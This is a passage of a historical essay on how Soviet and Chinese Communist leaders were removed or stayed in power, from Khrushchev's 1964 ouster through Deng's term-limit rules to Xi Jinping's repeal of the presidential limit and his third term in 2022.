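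Khrushchev at first dismissed the story as nonsense. A few days later Anastas Mikoyan, the head of state and Khrushchev's closest colleague, received Galyukov and had Sergei take notes. Sergei Khrushchev recalled that Mikoyan called the account very important, then vouched for Podgorny, Brezhnev and Shelepin as honest Communists. Khrushchev had no independent agency that could check the story, because Galyukov had accused Semichastny, the head of the KGB. He might still have questioned Ignatov, replaced Semichastny or stayed in Moscow, but he went on vacation to Pitsunda, on the Black Sea coast, and took Mikoyan with him.

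### Three days in October

On October 12 the Presidium members who worked in Moscow met without Khrushchev. Brezhnev, visibly nervous, chaired the meeting. They discussed how to bring Khrushchev back without alarming him, who should speak against him, and in what order. They decided Petro Shelest, the Ukrainian party leader, should speak early, because Khrushchev regarded the Ukrainian party as his main support and criticism from its leader would show him that he had lost its backing.

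Someone then had to telephone Khrushchev. Podgorny refused, saying that he had just reported to him and a second call would look suspicious. Brezhnev made the call at about nine in the evening. Shelest remembered him turning pale, with blue lips and a shaking voice. Brezhnev said that questions had come up about the memorandum on agriculture. Khrushchev complained that they could not manage a day without him, and said he would talk to Mikoyan. They waited an hour before he agreed to fly back the next morning.

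That day the group also wrote a resolution, which Mlechin prints. It called for an urgent discussion with Khrushchev about the November plenum and the next five-year plan, withdrew his memorandum on agriculture from the party organizations because its instructions were confused, and summoned the members of the Central Committee to Moscow. With this on paper, nobody present could later claim that they had only been talking. The summons was the riskiest step, because Khrushchev would have understood what it meant if anyone had told him. Memorie.al suggests that he could still have flown to a republic's capital and gathered loyal officials and officers there, but that he feared splitting the party. This assumes he grasped the danger while still in Pitsunda, and the accounts conflict on this. According to TIME's introduction to his son's memoir, he realized too late that the warning was true,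 while according to Mlechin he landed in Moscow suspecting nothing.

KGB chief Semichastny went alone to meet Khrushchev at the airport on October 13. When Khrushchev asked where the others were, Semichastny said they were waiting in the Kremlin. Semichastny's task was to replace Khrushchev's bodyguards and prevent any sudden move. Many years later, he claimed that Brezhnev had suggested killing Khrushchev because Brezhnev did not believe they could force him to resign. Mlechin writes that people who knew Brezhnev doubted this, and also repeats a story that Brezhnev broke down in tears and said that Khrushchev would kill them all.

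When the Presidium met at half past three, Khrushchev took the chairman's seat and asked what the matter was. Brezhnev spoke first, and one colleague after another attacked Khrushchev and demanded that he resign. They wanted a voluntary resignation because a leader who contested his dismissal could have claimed the right to address the Central Committee plenum. Mlechin thinks the plenum would have voted him out anyway, since its members could see which side was winning, but two or three old friends might have defended him, and the organizers wanted unanimity.

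Khrushchev resisted until late evening and then went home. He was still party leader and premier, but he could not get a call through to his wife in Czechoslovakia or his granddaughter in Kiev. Late that night he reached Mikoyan by telephone and said that he would not fight if they all wanted him to go. His son Sergei later learned that the line was bugged, so Khrushchev's opponents knew immediately. The next morning Khrushchev told the Presidium to write his resignation for him and he would sign it.

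In TIME's more dramatic reconstruction, Khrushchev answers his critics with a furious speech of three or four hours, loses a unanimous vote and demands a session of the Central Committee, and Mikhail Suslov replies that the members are already assembled and waiting. TIME also reported that the organizers had called in known opponents, such as the ambassador to India, and left out supporters, such as the ambassador in Washington. These details were published when people outside the leadership knew little, and the son's account of the telephone call fits better with Khrushchev's surrender the next morning. But whether or not Suslov made that reply, Khrushchev's opponents had already assembled the Central Committee, so appealing to it could not save him as it had in 1957.

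Outside the Kremlin there were few signs of what was happening. *Khrushchev in retirement* (2020), on Marjorie Farquharson's blog, translates an account by the historian Roy Medvedev, who writes that somebody disconnected all the government telephones in Moscow. Three cosmonauts who had just landed waited hours for the usual congratulations, which came from Brezhnev. When they asked after Khrushchev, who was flying to Moscow, Brezhnev paused and said that he was "up in the air". Medvedev writes that the plenum was the first in ten years to meet without Khrushchev's knowledge and consent.

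The plenum opened at 6 p.m. on October 14. Suslov spent two hours listing Khrushchev's errors, then announced that Khrushchev accepted the criticism and had asked not to speak. No member asked to speak, and the vote to remove him was unanimous. Someone also proposed expelling Khrushchev from the Central Committee, but this required a secret ballot. The organizers dropped the idea because they could not be sure of a unanimous result, so he kept his seat until the next party congress.

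The organizers of Khrushchev's removal needed the Central Committee's vote, and they spent months preparing it at serious risk to themselves. But they trusted their majority only in an open vote, where members could see how everyone else voted. Władysław Gomułka, the Polish party leader, told his own Central Committee that the change had taken place in full accordance with inner-party democracy (the Wilson Center's *Stenographic Protocol of the II Plenary Session of the Central Committee* (1964)). The procedure was correct, but Khrushchev had neither his own guards nor free use of a telephone while it took place.

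### The charges, and a rule about two posts

The public explanation for Khrushchev's removal was his age and health. John McCone, the CIA director, told President Johnson two days later that this was a cover story, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964). *Pravda* soon hinted at the real complaints by criticising "harebrained scheming", hasty decisions and "armchair methods", as NZPA-Reuter's *Revaluing Khrushchev* reported.

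Soviet officials were more specific with foreign communists. Boris Ponomarev, a party secretary, gave an Austrian delegation charges against Khrushchev that the CIA memorandum considered among the most plausible on record. He said Khrushchev had turned the quarrel with China into an exchange of insults with Mao, and that his erratic farm policies had led to record grain imports in 1963. He also said Khrushchev had promoted his family and his own personality cult while ignoring the Presidium, as when he made Egypt's president a Hero of the Soviet Union after it had voted against the award. Italian communists came away from Moscow with a similar complaint, that Khrushchev announced decisions in public so that his colleagues had to accept them.

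These charges were mostly about power rather than policy, though they came from the winners, so Torigian's caution applies to them too. The CIA analysts noticed that the new leaders quickly reversed two policies, the split of the party and the limits on private farm plots, but that both were too old to have triggered Khrushchev's removal. They concluded that his colleagues mainly objected to the way he ruled.

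The October plenum therefore resolved that one person should not again be both party leader and premier. Brezhnev became First Secretary and Aleksei Kosygin premier. CIA director John McCone thought the arrangement would be temporary and that a single leader would emerge, as after Stalin. The CIA memorandum, which reported the new rule only as a rumor, said the rule "could be thrown out the window" if Brezhnev came to dominate the party apparatus and bully the Presidium.

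Splitting the posts also made it unclear who was in charge in a crisis. The teletype link between Moscow and Washington, set up after the Cuban missile crisis, ended in the Kremlin near the premier's office, so Kosygin might have had to answer messages when Brezhnev wanted to dictate the replies. When the American ambassador asked who manned the Soviet end, Gromyko could not tell him. The analysts thought the need for a clear chain of command would push the leaders back toward one-man rule.

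### Which rules the officials kept

At first the leaders shared decisions. In *After Khrushchev*, Permyakov, Dzhalilov and Pivovarov (2022) studied the working notes of Presidium meetings from October 1964 to June 1965 and found lively discussion of farm reform, industrial planning and foreign policy. Brezhnev was not clearly in charge. According to a CIA study, Podgorny and Shelepin seemed to have more actual power than he did in the first months. Brezhnev won the contest inside the Secretariat, and the study dates his breakthrough to December 1965, when Podgorny left the Secretariat to become head of state.

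Brezhnev gave officials the job security that Khrushchev had denied them. On November 16, 1964, a month after removing Khrushchev, the Central Committee reunited the party committees he had split in 1962. Podgorny, who had been the most wholehearted supporter of the split, presented the report. The reunion also let Brezhnev appoint his own people in some places. In Kazakhstan, where the party newspaper had defended the split, Dinmukhamed Kunaev, a longtime associate of Brezhnev's, replaced the first secretary that December. Under the new slogan of "trust in cadres," however, most officials could expect to keep their jobs if they did their work and caused no trouble.

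The party congress of 1966 then repealed the turnover rules of 1961, dropping the quotas and the three-term limit and keeping only a general statement that committees should renew their membership while preserving continuity. The delegates were mostly party officials, voting on how long people like themselves could hold office. The effect showed in the Central Committee, where about four fifths of full members kept their seats in 1966, compared with about half in 1961. The same congress gave Brezhnev the title of General Secretary, which only Stalin had held before him.

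Unlike the turnover quotas, the ban on combining the two top posts survived, and no later Soviet leader was both party leader and premier. Dividing the posts gave Kosygin an office and made it harder for any one leader to dominate his colleagues, so the leadership had reason to defend the ban. The officials who had to enforce the quotas would have lost their own seats. A breach of the ban would also have been obvious, because one man would have held both jobs.

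The ban on one person serving as both party leader and premier did not cover the head of state, so Brezhnev could take that post without breaking it. In May 1977 the Central Committee dropped Podgorny from the Politburo, and in June Brezhnev replaced him as chairman of the Presidium of the Supreme Soviet, the formal head of state. No General Secretary had held that post before. Kosygin remained premier until 1980, but by then Brezhnev had long since replaced him as the Soviet Union's main negotiator with foreign leaders.

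Colleagues who might become rivals did not have secure tenure. In 1967 Yuri Andropov replaced Semichastny as head of the KGB, and Shelepin was moved to the trade unions, so the two men who had kept the plot against Khrushchev secret no longer held posts that could have helped them organize another. Of the eleven full members of the Politburo in 1966, six lost their seats between 1973 and 1978, among them Shelest, Shelepin and Podgorny. Brezhnev removed them one or two at a time and sent them into retirement or lesser jobs, so unlike Khrushchev, he never threatened enough people at once to unite them against him.

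Brezhnev usually took unexpected proposals from foreign governments to the Politburo before he answered them, and he avoided sweeping reforms that would have cost officials their posts. His power therefore never resembled Stalin's. But his colleagues stopped objecting to the flattery that they had listed among Khrushchev's offenses. Brezhnev became a marshal in 1976, received the highest Soviet award for wartime commanders in 1978, and won the Lenin Prize for literature in 1980 for memoirs that others had written. According to the Wilson Center's introduction to the 1957 transcripts, Central Committee plenums went back to unanimously approving prepared speeches and decisions.

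According to *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev 1981*, written by an official in the Central Committee's international department, Brezhnev sent his colleagues a draft of his report to the party congress in early 1981. Chernyaev's boss, Ponomarev, discovered that the other Politburo members and secretaries had added written praise to their comments on the text. Ponomarev, who had accused Khrushchev of fostering a cult in 1964, then sat down to write some praise of his own.

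By then leaders had no orderly way to retire. If terms were counted from 1961, the three-term limit would have applied to Brezhnev, Kosygin, Suslov and Podgorny at the 1976 congress, and each would have needed three quarters of the votes in a secret ballot to remain in office. Without the rule, they stayed, and the average age of the Politburo's full members rose from about 58 in 1966 to 69 in 1981. In Magaloni's account, a party needs both secure posts and regular succession to keep ambitious men loyal, and the Brezhnev leadership provided only secure posts. Brezhnev was seriously ill for years, but his colleagues had little to gain from removing a leader who left them in place, and anyone who proposed it would have risked his own position. Suslov died in office in January 1982 at 79, and Brezhnev in November at 75. The Politburo replaced Brezhnev with Andropov, who was 68 and had failing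 kidneys, and fifteen months later replaced Andropov with Konstantin Chernenko, who was 72 and also ill.

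## Rules written in China after Mao, 1976–2012

In August 1980, the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping told the Politburo that "No leading cadre should hold any office indefinitely." Over the next quarter century, the Chinese Communist Party limited the terms of officials from county party secretaries up to the head of state. In 2002 and again in 2012, its top leader stepped down in reasonable health, which no Soviet leader had done voluntarily. But the party never adopted a written term limit for its two most powerful posts, general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission, which commands the army.

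### What Deng wanted to prevent

Mao Zedong led the party until he died in September 1976, and even his senior colleagues were not safe. Nathan (2003), in *Authoritarian Resilience*, recounts the fates of Mao's chosen successors. Red Guards seized Liu Shaoqi, the head of state, and he died in prison. Lin Biao allegedly plotted against Mao and died in a plane crash while fleeing. Hua Guofeng, the last choice, had little claim to the succession beyond Mao's word.

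A month after Mao's death, Hua and a group of party veterans sent the Central Guard Unit, the leaders' own bodyguards, to arrest the "Gang of Four". The four were Mao's widow Jiang Qing and three allies who had risen in the Cultural Revolution of 1966–1976. Shih, in a review of Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion*, notes that they had expected to share power with Hua. Like Beria's colleagues in 1953, Hua's group made the arrests first and dealt with party procedure later.

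On August 18, 1980, in *On the Reform of the System of Party and State Leadership*, Deng described how power had moved upward in two steps. First, party committees took over decisions that belonged to government offices and factories. Then a few secretaries, above all the first secretary, came to decide everything within each committee, and committees seldom voted. Most officials could decide nothing and spent their days asking for instructions, while the few who could decide had too much to do and made mistakes. Deng blamed this partly on China's imperial past and partly on the Communist International, whose member parties had concentrated power in individual leaders.

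Deng thought that Mao had respected collective leadership until the mid-1950s, but the party had never made it a strict system, so nothing preserved it once Mao lost interest. He therefore blamed institutions more than Mao's character. He recalled that Mao had once said Stalin's abuses could not have happened in Britain, France or the United States, but had then left China's own system as it was.

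Deng attributed life tenure to the leaders' ages. They had been young during the revolutionary wars and in their prime in the 1950s, so nobody had thought about retirement. By 1980 they were old and held posts that younger officials needed. Deng proposed fixed terms and retirement rules for every category of leading official, and insisted that a party secretary should have one vote like everybody else. Veterans would move to a new advisory commission, where they could offer guidance without running anything.

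Every enforcement body in this plan belonged to the party. Deng wanted organizations to "exercise impartial supervision", but he also said the reform was meant to strengthen the party's leadership. Six years later, in remarks to economic officials, Deng (1986) praised the existing structure for allowing quick decisions and warned that too much emphasis on checks and balances might cause problems.

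Deng also put the 1980 speech to immediate use. He opened by announcing that Hua, who was then party chairman, military commission chairman and premier, would hand the premiership to Zhao Ziyang, saying it was bad for one person to hold too many posts. Deng and four other veterans gave up their vice-premierships at the same time, a much smaller loss than Hua's.

### The rules and whom they covered

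In February 1980, six months before the speech, the Central Committee adopted the first rules, a set of principles for political life inside the party. They required committees to decide major questions collectively and treated the secretary as an equal member. The principles applied to party organizations at every level but set no terms or retirement ages.

In September 1982 a party congress adopted a new party constitution that abolished the chairmanship, the post Mao had held, and left a general secretary as the highest party officer. It prohibited personality cults and forbade any leader to rule arbitrarily or stand above the organization. In the newspaper report *Personality cults out*, a diplomat in Beijing who was impressed by the new text said nobody would ever wield Mao's power again. The constitution stated that leading posts were not for life, but it set no limit on how long anyone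 could hold one.

The state constitution of December 1982 was more exact, limiting the president, vice president, premier, vice-premiers and chairman of the legislature to two consecutive five-year terms. The presidency was then largely ceremonial. Its limit began to matter in 1993, when Jiang Zemin, already general secretary and military commission chairman, also became president. Later leaders also held all three posts, though the premier was always someone else. Deng had criticized this kind of accumulation of posts in 1980.

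Rules for officials below the top leadership came later and were more detailed. China Daily's *CPC regulations target nepotism in govt* (2006) reported three regulations that the Central Committee's General Office issued that August. Officials were to serve full five-year terms and could not be reappointed to a post after two consecutive terms in it. Anyone who had held a post at county level or above for ten years had to move to a new post elsewhere. The drafters worried about short tenures as well as long ones. *Policies aim to avoid corruption* (Fu, 2006) reported that the city of Handan had seven mayors between 1993 and 2004.

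The Chinese text of the companion regulation on family ties, *党政领导干部任职回避暂行规定* (2006), did not mention the Politburo or the general secretary, although the reports describe the regulations as applying to officials of the Central Committee. It covered the leaders of the Central Committee's working departments and local leaders from the county upward. At the party's central discipline commission and the Supreme Court, it covered the deputy heads but not the heads.

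The party set age limits for Politburo members but did not publish them as a rule. In 1997 the Politburo agreed informally that senior leaders should not start another term once they had reached 70. In 2002 Jiang lowered the limit, so that leaders could start a new term at 67 but had to retire at 68, which officials summed up as "seven up, eight down". Fewsmith (2021), in *Balances, Norms and Institutions*, adds that ordinary Central Committee members retired at 65, with a few exceptions, and that nobody older than 63 joined the committee.

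By 2006 the limits on the main posts were as follows.

| Post | Written term limit | Unwritten age limit |
|---|---|---|
| State president | Two consecutive five-year terms | None specific to the post |
| Premier | Two consecutive five-year terms | 68 for a new term, as a Politburo member |
| Department heads and local leaders from the county up | Two consecutive five-year terms in the same post | Retirement ages that varied with rank |
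| Ordinary Politburo members | None | 68 for a new term |
| General secretary | None | 68 for a new term, with no precedent for refusing to go |
| Chairman of the Central Military Commission | None | None |

The posts of party general secretary and chairman of the Central Military Commission had no written term limit. They carried control of appointments and the army, so someone who held both could lose the presidency and still run the country.

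### Deng removes Hua Guofeng

While the party was writing rules against one-man rule, Deng was removing Hua, who, recent evidence suggests, had not practiced it. The official story held that Hua opposed reform and wanted a smaller version of Mao's cult. Torigian disputes both charges in a Democracy Paradox interview, *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is*. He thinks Hua took consensus decision-making seriously, and that the leaders after 1976 broadly agreed on the need for drastic change. In his view, Deng and Hua were competing over who had earned the right to lead.

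The veterans thought Deng had a much stronger claim to lead than Hua. He had joined the party long before Hua and had directed two field armies in the Huaihai campaign, one of the decisive battles of the civil war. Hua had risen quickly during the Cultural Revolution, which the veterans hated, so they could suspect him of sympathizing with it. Deng also paid little attention to procedure. Torigian describes him meeting dozens of people to organize against Hua while Hua was abroad.

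The February 1980 plenum that adopted the principles of inner-party life also accepted the resignations of four Politburo members who stood in Deng's way. One was Wang Dongxing, who had controlled the leaders' bodyguards when they arrested the Gang of Four. Hua lost the premiership that September. In June 1981 the Central Committee accepted his resignation from his other two top posts and made Hu Yaobang party chairman and Deng chairman of the military commission.

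Hua did not fight, although prominent people urged him to. Torigian thinks he had seen decades of infighting damage the party and would not put it through more. It is hard to know how good his chances were. He headed both the party and the army, and the system favors whoever holds those posts, but Torigian grants that Deng might have won anyway. Unlike Khrushchev, who had Marshal Zhukov's support in 1957, Hua had no such ally and did not want to find one.

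### Elders above the rules

Deng never became party leader or head of state. When the new leadership took office in 1982, he officially ranked third on the Politburo Standing Committee, the small group that runs the Politburo's daily business, behind Hu Yaobang and an elderly marshal. But Hu, the general secretary, could not control the other leaders as his title suggested. Fewsmith describes informal balances between Deng's reformers and conservative veterans, the most important of whom was Chen Yun, a Politburo member since the 1930s. Zhao was premier and led the party's economic policy group, but he could not choose the head of the State Planning Commission. Hu was responsible for ideology, but a protégé of his conservative critics ran the Propaganda Department.

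Under these conditions the new rules of collective leadership had little effect. According to Torigian, the Standing Committee did not meet, because Deng did not want to give the other elders a chance to speak there. The Secretariat under Hu made the decisions instead. The elders resented the Secretariat for acting without consulting them, but Hu had no regular meeting where he could find out whom he had to consult.

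Hu lost his post as general secretary in January 1987, after student protests for which the elders blamed him. Senior leaders and veterans criticized him at a series of meetings, and an enlarged Politburo session that included elders from the advisory commission accepted his resignation. Under the party constitution, only the Central Committee could elect a general secretary, but it did not confirm the change until months later. Unlike the plotters of 1964, Deng and the elders did not need to secure a Central Committee majority first.

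That autumn several elders retired from the Standing Committee, and the party changed its rules to accommodate them. Its 1982 constitution had required the chairman of the military commission to be a member of the Standing Committee. The 1987 congress dropped this requirement so that Deng could leave the committee and remain chairman of the commission. Nathan reports that the Politburo also passed a secret resolution that year giving Deng, Chen Yun and Li Xiannian the right to intervene in its decisions.

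The elders used the right in 1989. Zhao, by then general secretary, opposed the use of force against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. They dismissed him and, according to Nathan, overrode the Politburo to install Jiang Zemin, the party secretary of Shanghai. The Central Committee ratified the decision in June, after the army had cleared the square.

China in the 1980s therefore had people able to remove a party leader, and they did so twice in three years. But they were old men whose power came from their revolutionary careers and, in Deng's case, from the army. Nobody could remove Deng. His advisory commission was meant to ease veterans out of office, and it probably did make retirement easier to accept, since they kept their standing. Khrushchev had offered Soviet officials nothing comparable for giving up their seats. But the arrangement also left China with a group of retired men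 who had more power than the officials who had replaced them.

### The handovers of 2002 and 2012

Jiang was the weakest general secretary yet when he took over. He had little experience in Beijing, and the brothers Yang Shangkun and Yang Baibing, who controlled the army, were hostile to him. *Authoritarian Resilience Revisited*, a 2019 debate between Fewsmith and Nathan, includes Fewsmith's account of how Jiang survived. Jiang was so cautious about economic reform in 1991 that Deng nearly replaced him. After the 1992 congress, Deng instead purged the Yang brothers, which let Jiang start promoting his own officers. By 1995, with several of the elders dead and Deng's health failing, Jiang could arrest Chen Xitong, Beijing's party secretary and an ally of Deng's.

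Deng had also settled who would follow Jiang. In 1992 he had Hu Jintao, then 49, placed on the Standing Committee as its youngest member. He meant each leader to choose his successor's successor, so that nobody could prolong his own power by picking his heir. Fewsmith points out that this was odd, because Deng had designated two successors after telling the journalist Oriana Fallaci that it was "feudal" for a leader to designate even his own.

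The unwritten age limits were first used against Jiang's rivals. In 1997 the Politburo agreed on a limit of 70. Jiang was 71, but he obtained a one-time exception by promising to retire in 2002. The rule removed Qiao Shi, his most serious rival on the Standing Committee. As he left office, Qiao told senior party members that Deng had named Hu Jintao as Jiang's successor and that the Standing Committee had approved the choice. In 2002 the party lowered the limit to 68, which removed Li Ruihuan, another of Jiang's opponents.

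Jiang, then 76, kept his promise at the congress of November 2002, and Hu became general secretary. Nathan, writing during the transfer, called it the most orderly and rule-bound succession in modern Chinese history outside democratic Taiwan. He expected Jiang to complete it in March 2003 by giving up both the presidency and the chairmanship of the military commission. Nathan acknowledged that the chairmanship had never had a term or age limit and that the 1997 decision did not explicitly cover it, but he thought the age rule would require Jiang to step down.

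Jiang gave up the presidency, which had a term limit in the constitution, and kept the chairmanship of the military commission until September 2004. Nathan had reported that some senior officers wanted him to stay and that the leadership ignored them, but he stayed for nearly two more years. Jiang also left Hu a Standing Committee enlarged from seven members to nine, which made room for two more of Jiang's protégés. Fewsmith found that in ten years as general secretary Hu never managed to appoint his own followers as vice-chairmen of the military commission.

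In November 2012 Hu gave up the party leadership and the military commission on the same day, and Xi Jinping took over both. Hu was 69, past the unwritten age limit, and the constitution required him to leave the presidency the following March. A leader with more allies might have tried to keep the military commission, as Jiang had, but the incoming premier, Li Keqiang, was the only one of Hu's associates to join the new Standing Committee. At least three of its seven members had come up through Jiang's network. This fits Meng's finding from Africa that leaders accept limits when they are weak.

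### Were these institutions?

Nathan has evidence beyond the transfer of 2002 that the rules had become real. Jiang was the first leader of the People's Republic who did not choose his successor. When the leaders picked a new premier, they took Wen Jiabao, the candidate of the outgoing premier Zhu Rongji, over two men whom Jiang preferred. The candidates had also come through a long selection. In 1983 the party's Organization Department had drawn up a list of promising younger officials, and five of the nine Standing Committee members of 2002 had been full or alternate members of the Central Committee twenty years earlier. Faction leaders still pushed their own people, but they had to choose among candidates with long records of competent administration.

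Nathan also gave reasons to expect the rules to last. The factions were balanced, they had learned from the party's history, and the "absence of anyone with supreme power" to upset the rules helped make them self-reinforcing. But he claimed only that the 2002 succession made similar ones more likely.

Fewsmith replies that this was a balance of patrons that observers mistook for a set of rules. He defines institutions as widely accepted rules that leaders cannot easily change, and he thinks these need a third party outside the contest to enforce them, which China lacked. Balances shift as people die or fall from power, and a new general secretary always has a strong motive to upset them. The new leader inherits a Politburo of about 25 people, some of them unfriendly, and needs loyalists in charge of personnel, propaganda, the police and the army to get anything done. Fewsmith argues that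 this need arises because the party governs by handing tasks down from level to level, which requires trusted subordinates at each.

Fewsmith is persuasive about motives, since Jiang plainly introduced the age limits to be rid of particular men. But the rules outlasted that purpose. Jiang had secured Qiao's removal by publicly promising to retire, and five years later that promise was one of the main reasons nobody seriously considered keeping him. The age limit of 68 still applied in 2012, long after Li Ruihuan had gone. Fewsmith does show that the age rule had a limited effect. It determined who had to leave, but patrons bargained over who replaced them. In 2012 three Politburo members young enough for the Standing Committee did not get seats, two of them Hu's protégés.

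Nathan and Fewsmith also disagree about Bo Xilai, the party chief of Chongqing, who campaigned almost openly for promotion after the 2007 congress passed him over in favor of Xi. He lost his post in 2012 and went to prison. Nathan thinks Bo had stretched the party's norms, so his fall did not weaken them. Fewsmith thinks Bo was conspiring with Zhou Yongkang, the Standing Committee member in charge of the police, and calls the affair a failed coup, which is hard to reconcile with settled rules of succession.

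Torigian is more skeptical than either about where the rules came from. He does not regard Deng as an institution-builder, given how Deng removed Hua and insisted on a "core". Shih, who admires Torigian's book, thinks it dismisses institutions too quickly. People who keep following a procedure can make it more credible and harder to break, even if no outsider enforces it. No county chief tried for the leadership after Mao, and neither did generals who commanded hundreds of thousands of troops, because everyone took for granted the rules of party hierarchy and party control of the army.

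Fewsmith's requirement of an outside enforcer helps explain why the Chinese rules worked unevenly, though it is hard to apply as it stands, because no dictatorship has such an enforcer at the top and so none could have institutions by that standard. The provincial committee or the party center could transfer a county party secretary when his ten years were up, whether or not he wanted to go. A general secretary had no formal superior in the party, but for most of the period Deng and the other elders unofficially acted as one. Deng chose Jiang, nearly dismissed him, and chose his successor. The choice of successor still held five years after Deng's death because other senior leaders knew about it and had reason to defend it.

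Svolik, using China as an example in his book, expected Xi to serve no more than two five-year terms and to answer to party institutions that balanced the main coalitions. A written rule limited the presidency to two terms until the legislature deleted it in 2018. For the party and military leadership, the expectation rested on Jiang's promise, Hu's weakness and the influence of retired leaders. Jiang, the most powerful of those retired leaders, was 86 when Xi took over in November 2012.

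## How Xi Jinping set the rules aside, 2012–2026

By the customs of the previous two decades, Xi Jinping should have retired at the party congress of October 2022. He had led the party for ten years, and at 69 he was past the unwritten age limit of 68. He took a third term instead, and analysts widely expect him to take a fourth in 2027. He did not have to break any written rule on tenure. In 2018 the legislature had repealed the only one that applied to him, the two-term limit on the state presidency, by the procedure the constitution required. The other limits were customs, and they held only if his colleagues were willing to insist on them.

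### Decisions move into Xi's commissions

The party's 1980 principles called for collective decisions. Under Hu Jintao, the nine members of the Politburo Standing Committee applied this by dividing the fields of government among themselves, and they seldom interfered in one another's. Zhou Yongkang controlled the police and the courts, for example, and the premier, Wen Jiabao, led the party group that set economic policy.

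Xi left the Standing Committee and the Politburo in place but changed who prepared their decisions. In November 2013 the Central Committee approved two new party bodies, one to direct reforms across the government and one for national security, and Xi led both. By mid-2014 he also headed the groups for internet policy and for the economy. In March 2018 the party turned several of these groups into permanent commissions. The head of such a body hears proposals early, sets the agenda and can send instructions straight to ministries, so the Politburo probably had less left to decide when a question reached it. From October 2017 Politburo members also had to submit annual written reports on their work to the Central Committee and to Xi, as subordinates would.

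Li Keqiang, who succeeded Wen as premier in 2013, lost the most from this and had the best reason to object. But he was the only one of Hu's associates on the Standing Committee, and no rule reserved the economic group for the premier. Hu had headed the foreign affairs group, so each of Xi's new chairmanships looked like ordinary practice. The rule on collective decisions set no limit on chairmanships, so a colleague who wanted to complain would have had to say how many were too many.

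### The "core"

Deng Xiaoping called Mao, himself and Jiang Zemin "core" leaders in 1989, when he was trying to give Jiang some authority. The title carries no defined powers, but it implies that the holder's view prevails when the leaders disagree. The party never gave the title to Hu.

Early in 2016 provincial party secretaries began calling Xi the "core" in their speeches, and the others had to decide whether to join in. That October a Central Committee plenum adopted the title in its communique. It also approved updated rules for political life inside the party, which prohibited flattery of leaders and any violation of collective leadership, whatever the reason. Any member could have pointed out that the title and the rules conflicted, but none is known to have done so, and there was little to gain from being the first. Huang Xingguo, who ran Tianjin, was among the first to use the title,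 but this did not protect him, and he came under investigation about six weeks before the plenum.

### No heir in 2017

Hu Jintao joined the Standing Committee ten years before he became general secretary, and Xi joined it five years before. A visible heir limits a leader in his second term, because ambitious officials start to seek the heir's favor. Under the custom of promoting the heir early, the party congress of October 2017 should have added someone to the committee who was young enough to lead from 2022 to 2032.

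Two members of the 2012 Politburo were young enough to succeed Xi and serve two terms, Hu Chunhua of Guangdong and Sun Zhengcai of Chongqing, both born in 1963. The party removed Sun in July 2017, three months before that year's party congress, and a court later sentenced him to life in prison for bribery. Hu stayed on the Politburo but did not rise further. The youngest man on the new Standing Committee, Zhao Leji, was 60, which left him time for only one term as leader under the age limit.

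Senior leaders had defended Deng's chosen successor in 2002, but in 2017 they had no one to defend because the party had not promised the succession to anyone. Jiang was 91, and Hu Jintao had never built a following strong enough to insist on a successor. The 2017 congress also wrote Xi's name into the party's charter, making him the first living leader since Mao to be named there (BOFIT 2018). After that, rivals could accuse an official who disagreed with Xi of opposing party doctrine.

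The age limit still applied to others in 2017. Wang Qishan, who had run Xi's anti-corruption campaign, left the Standing Committee at 69. Five months later the legislature made him vice president with one vote against, according to DW's *China's President Xi Jinping sworn in again* (2018).

### The vote of March 2018

The two-term limit on the presidency was the clearest rule in the system, and everyone knew when Xi's second term would end. Removing the limit from Article 79 of the state constitution required a two-thirds majority of the National People's Congress, the legislature, so the change had to happen in public.

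The Central Committee discussed constitutional changes at a plenum in January 2018, but its communique did not mention the presidential term limit. Made in China Journal's *Constitutional Amendment Approved by the National People's Congress* records that Xinhua, the state news agency, published the proposal to repeal the limit on February 25. The National People's Congress approved the repeal only two weeks later, on March 11, in a package of 21 amendments. Another amendment moved the supremacy of the Communist Party from the preamble into Article 1, according to Human Rights in China (2018), an advocacy group that opposed the changes.

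The amendment passed with 2,958 votes in favor, two against and three abstentions. South China Morning Post also reports one invalid ballot and 16 absent deputies, for a total of 2,980. The amendment therefore needed 1,987 votes, and would have failed only if at least 994 deputies had withheld theirs. The ballot was secret, but a deputy who wanted to vote no had no safe way to find out whether 993 others felt the same. Xi cast the first ballot, to applause, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). Six days later all 2,970 deputies present elected him to a second term.

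A spokesperson for the legislature said the change would help in "strengthening and perfecting" the country's leadership system, according to a summary of the amendments at the National Security Archive. The reasoning was that the same man customarily held all three top posts, but only the presidency had a term limit. Repealing that limit made the three posts consistent. Limiting the other two would also have done so, and would have been closer to what Deng had asked for in 1980.

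Only the members of the Central Committee had a real chance to object, in January, before the public knew about the amendment. What they said is unknown. Cai Xia, a retired professor at the party's own training school, claimed in a recording that leaked in 2020 that Xi had forced the committee to accept the amendment, but she was not a member, and the party expelled her soon afterwards. Open criticism came from people who held no office. Li Datong, a former newspaper editor, urged Beijing's deputies to vote against the change, and many others complained online until censors removed their posts.

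### The congress of 2022

The repeal removed only the presidential term limit. To remain in power, Xi also had to get past the party's unwritten age limit, "seven up, eight down", under which leaders aged 68 or older at a party congress retired. In October 2016 Deng Maosheng, an official in the party's policy research office, told reporters that the phrase was folklore, so officials had six years' warning before Xi stayed on at 69 in 2022.

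In October 2022 the party still applied the age limit to some people and ignored it for others. Xi stayed in office at 69, General Zhang Youxia stayed at 72 and became the senior vice-chairman of the military commission, and Wang Yi, the foreign minister, joined the Politburo at 69. Most others of that age retired. Some younger officials also lost their seats. Li Keqiang and Wang Yang, both 67, could have served again under the old custom but left the Central Committee, while Wang Huning, also 67, kept his place on the Standing Committee. Hu Chunhua lost his Politburo seat at 59. The age limit had once applied regardless of what the leader thought of the people it retired, but in 2022, as far as outsiders can tell, Xi's preferences decided who left.

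On October 23 the new Central Committee elected Xi general secretary and military commission chairman for a third time, at a session he presided over, according to Xinhua's *Xi Jinping elected general secretary of CPC Central Committee*. Four of the other six members of the Standing Committee were new. Li Qiang and Cai Qi had worked under Xi in Zhejiang province, and Ding Xuexiang had worked for him in Shanghai. Li Qiang became premier the next spring without first serving as a vice-premier, the usual preparation for the job.

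Retired leaders had guaranteed earlier successions but could not guarantee one in 2022. Jiang was 96 and died five weeks after the congress. Attendants led Hu Jintao out of the closing session, apparently against his wishes. Xinhua said he was unwell, and nobody outside the leadership knows whether that was the only reason. In March 2023 the legislature gave Xi his third term as president by 2,952 votes to none.

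### A fifth of the committee gone

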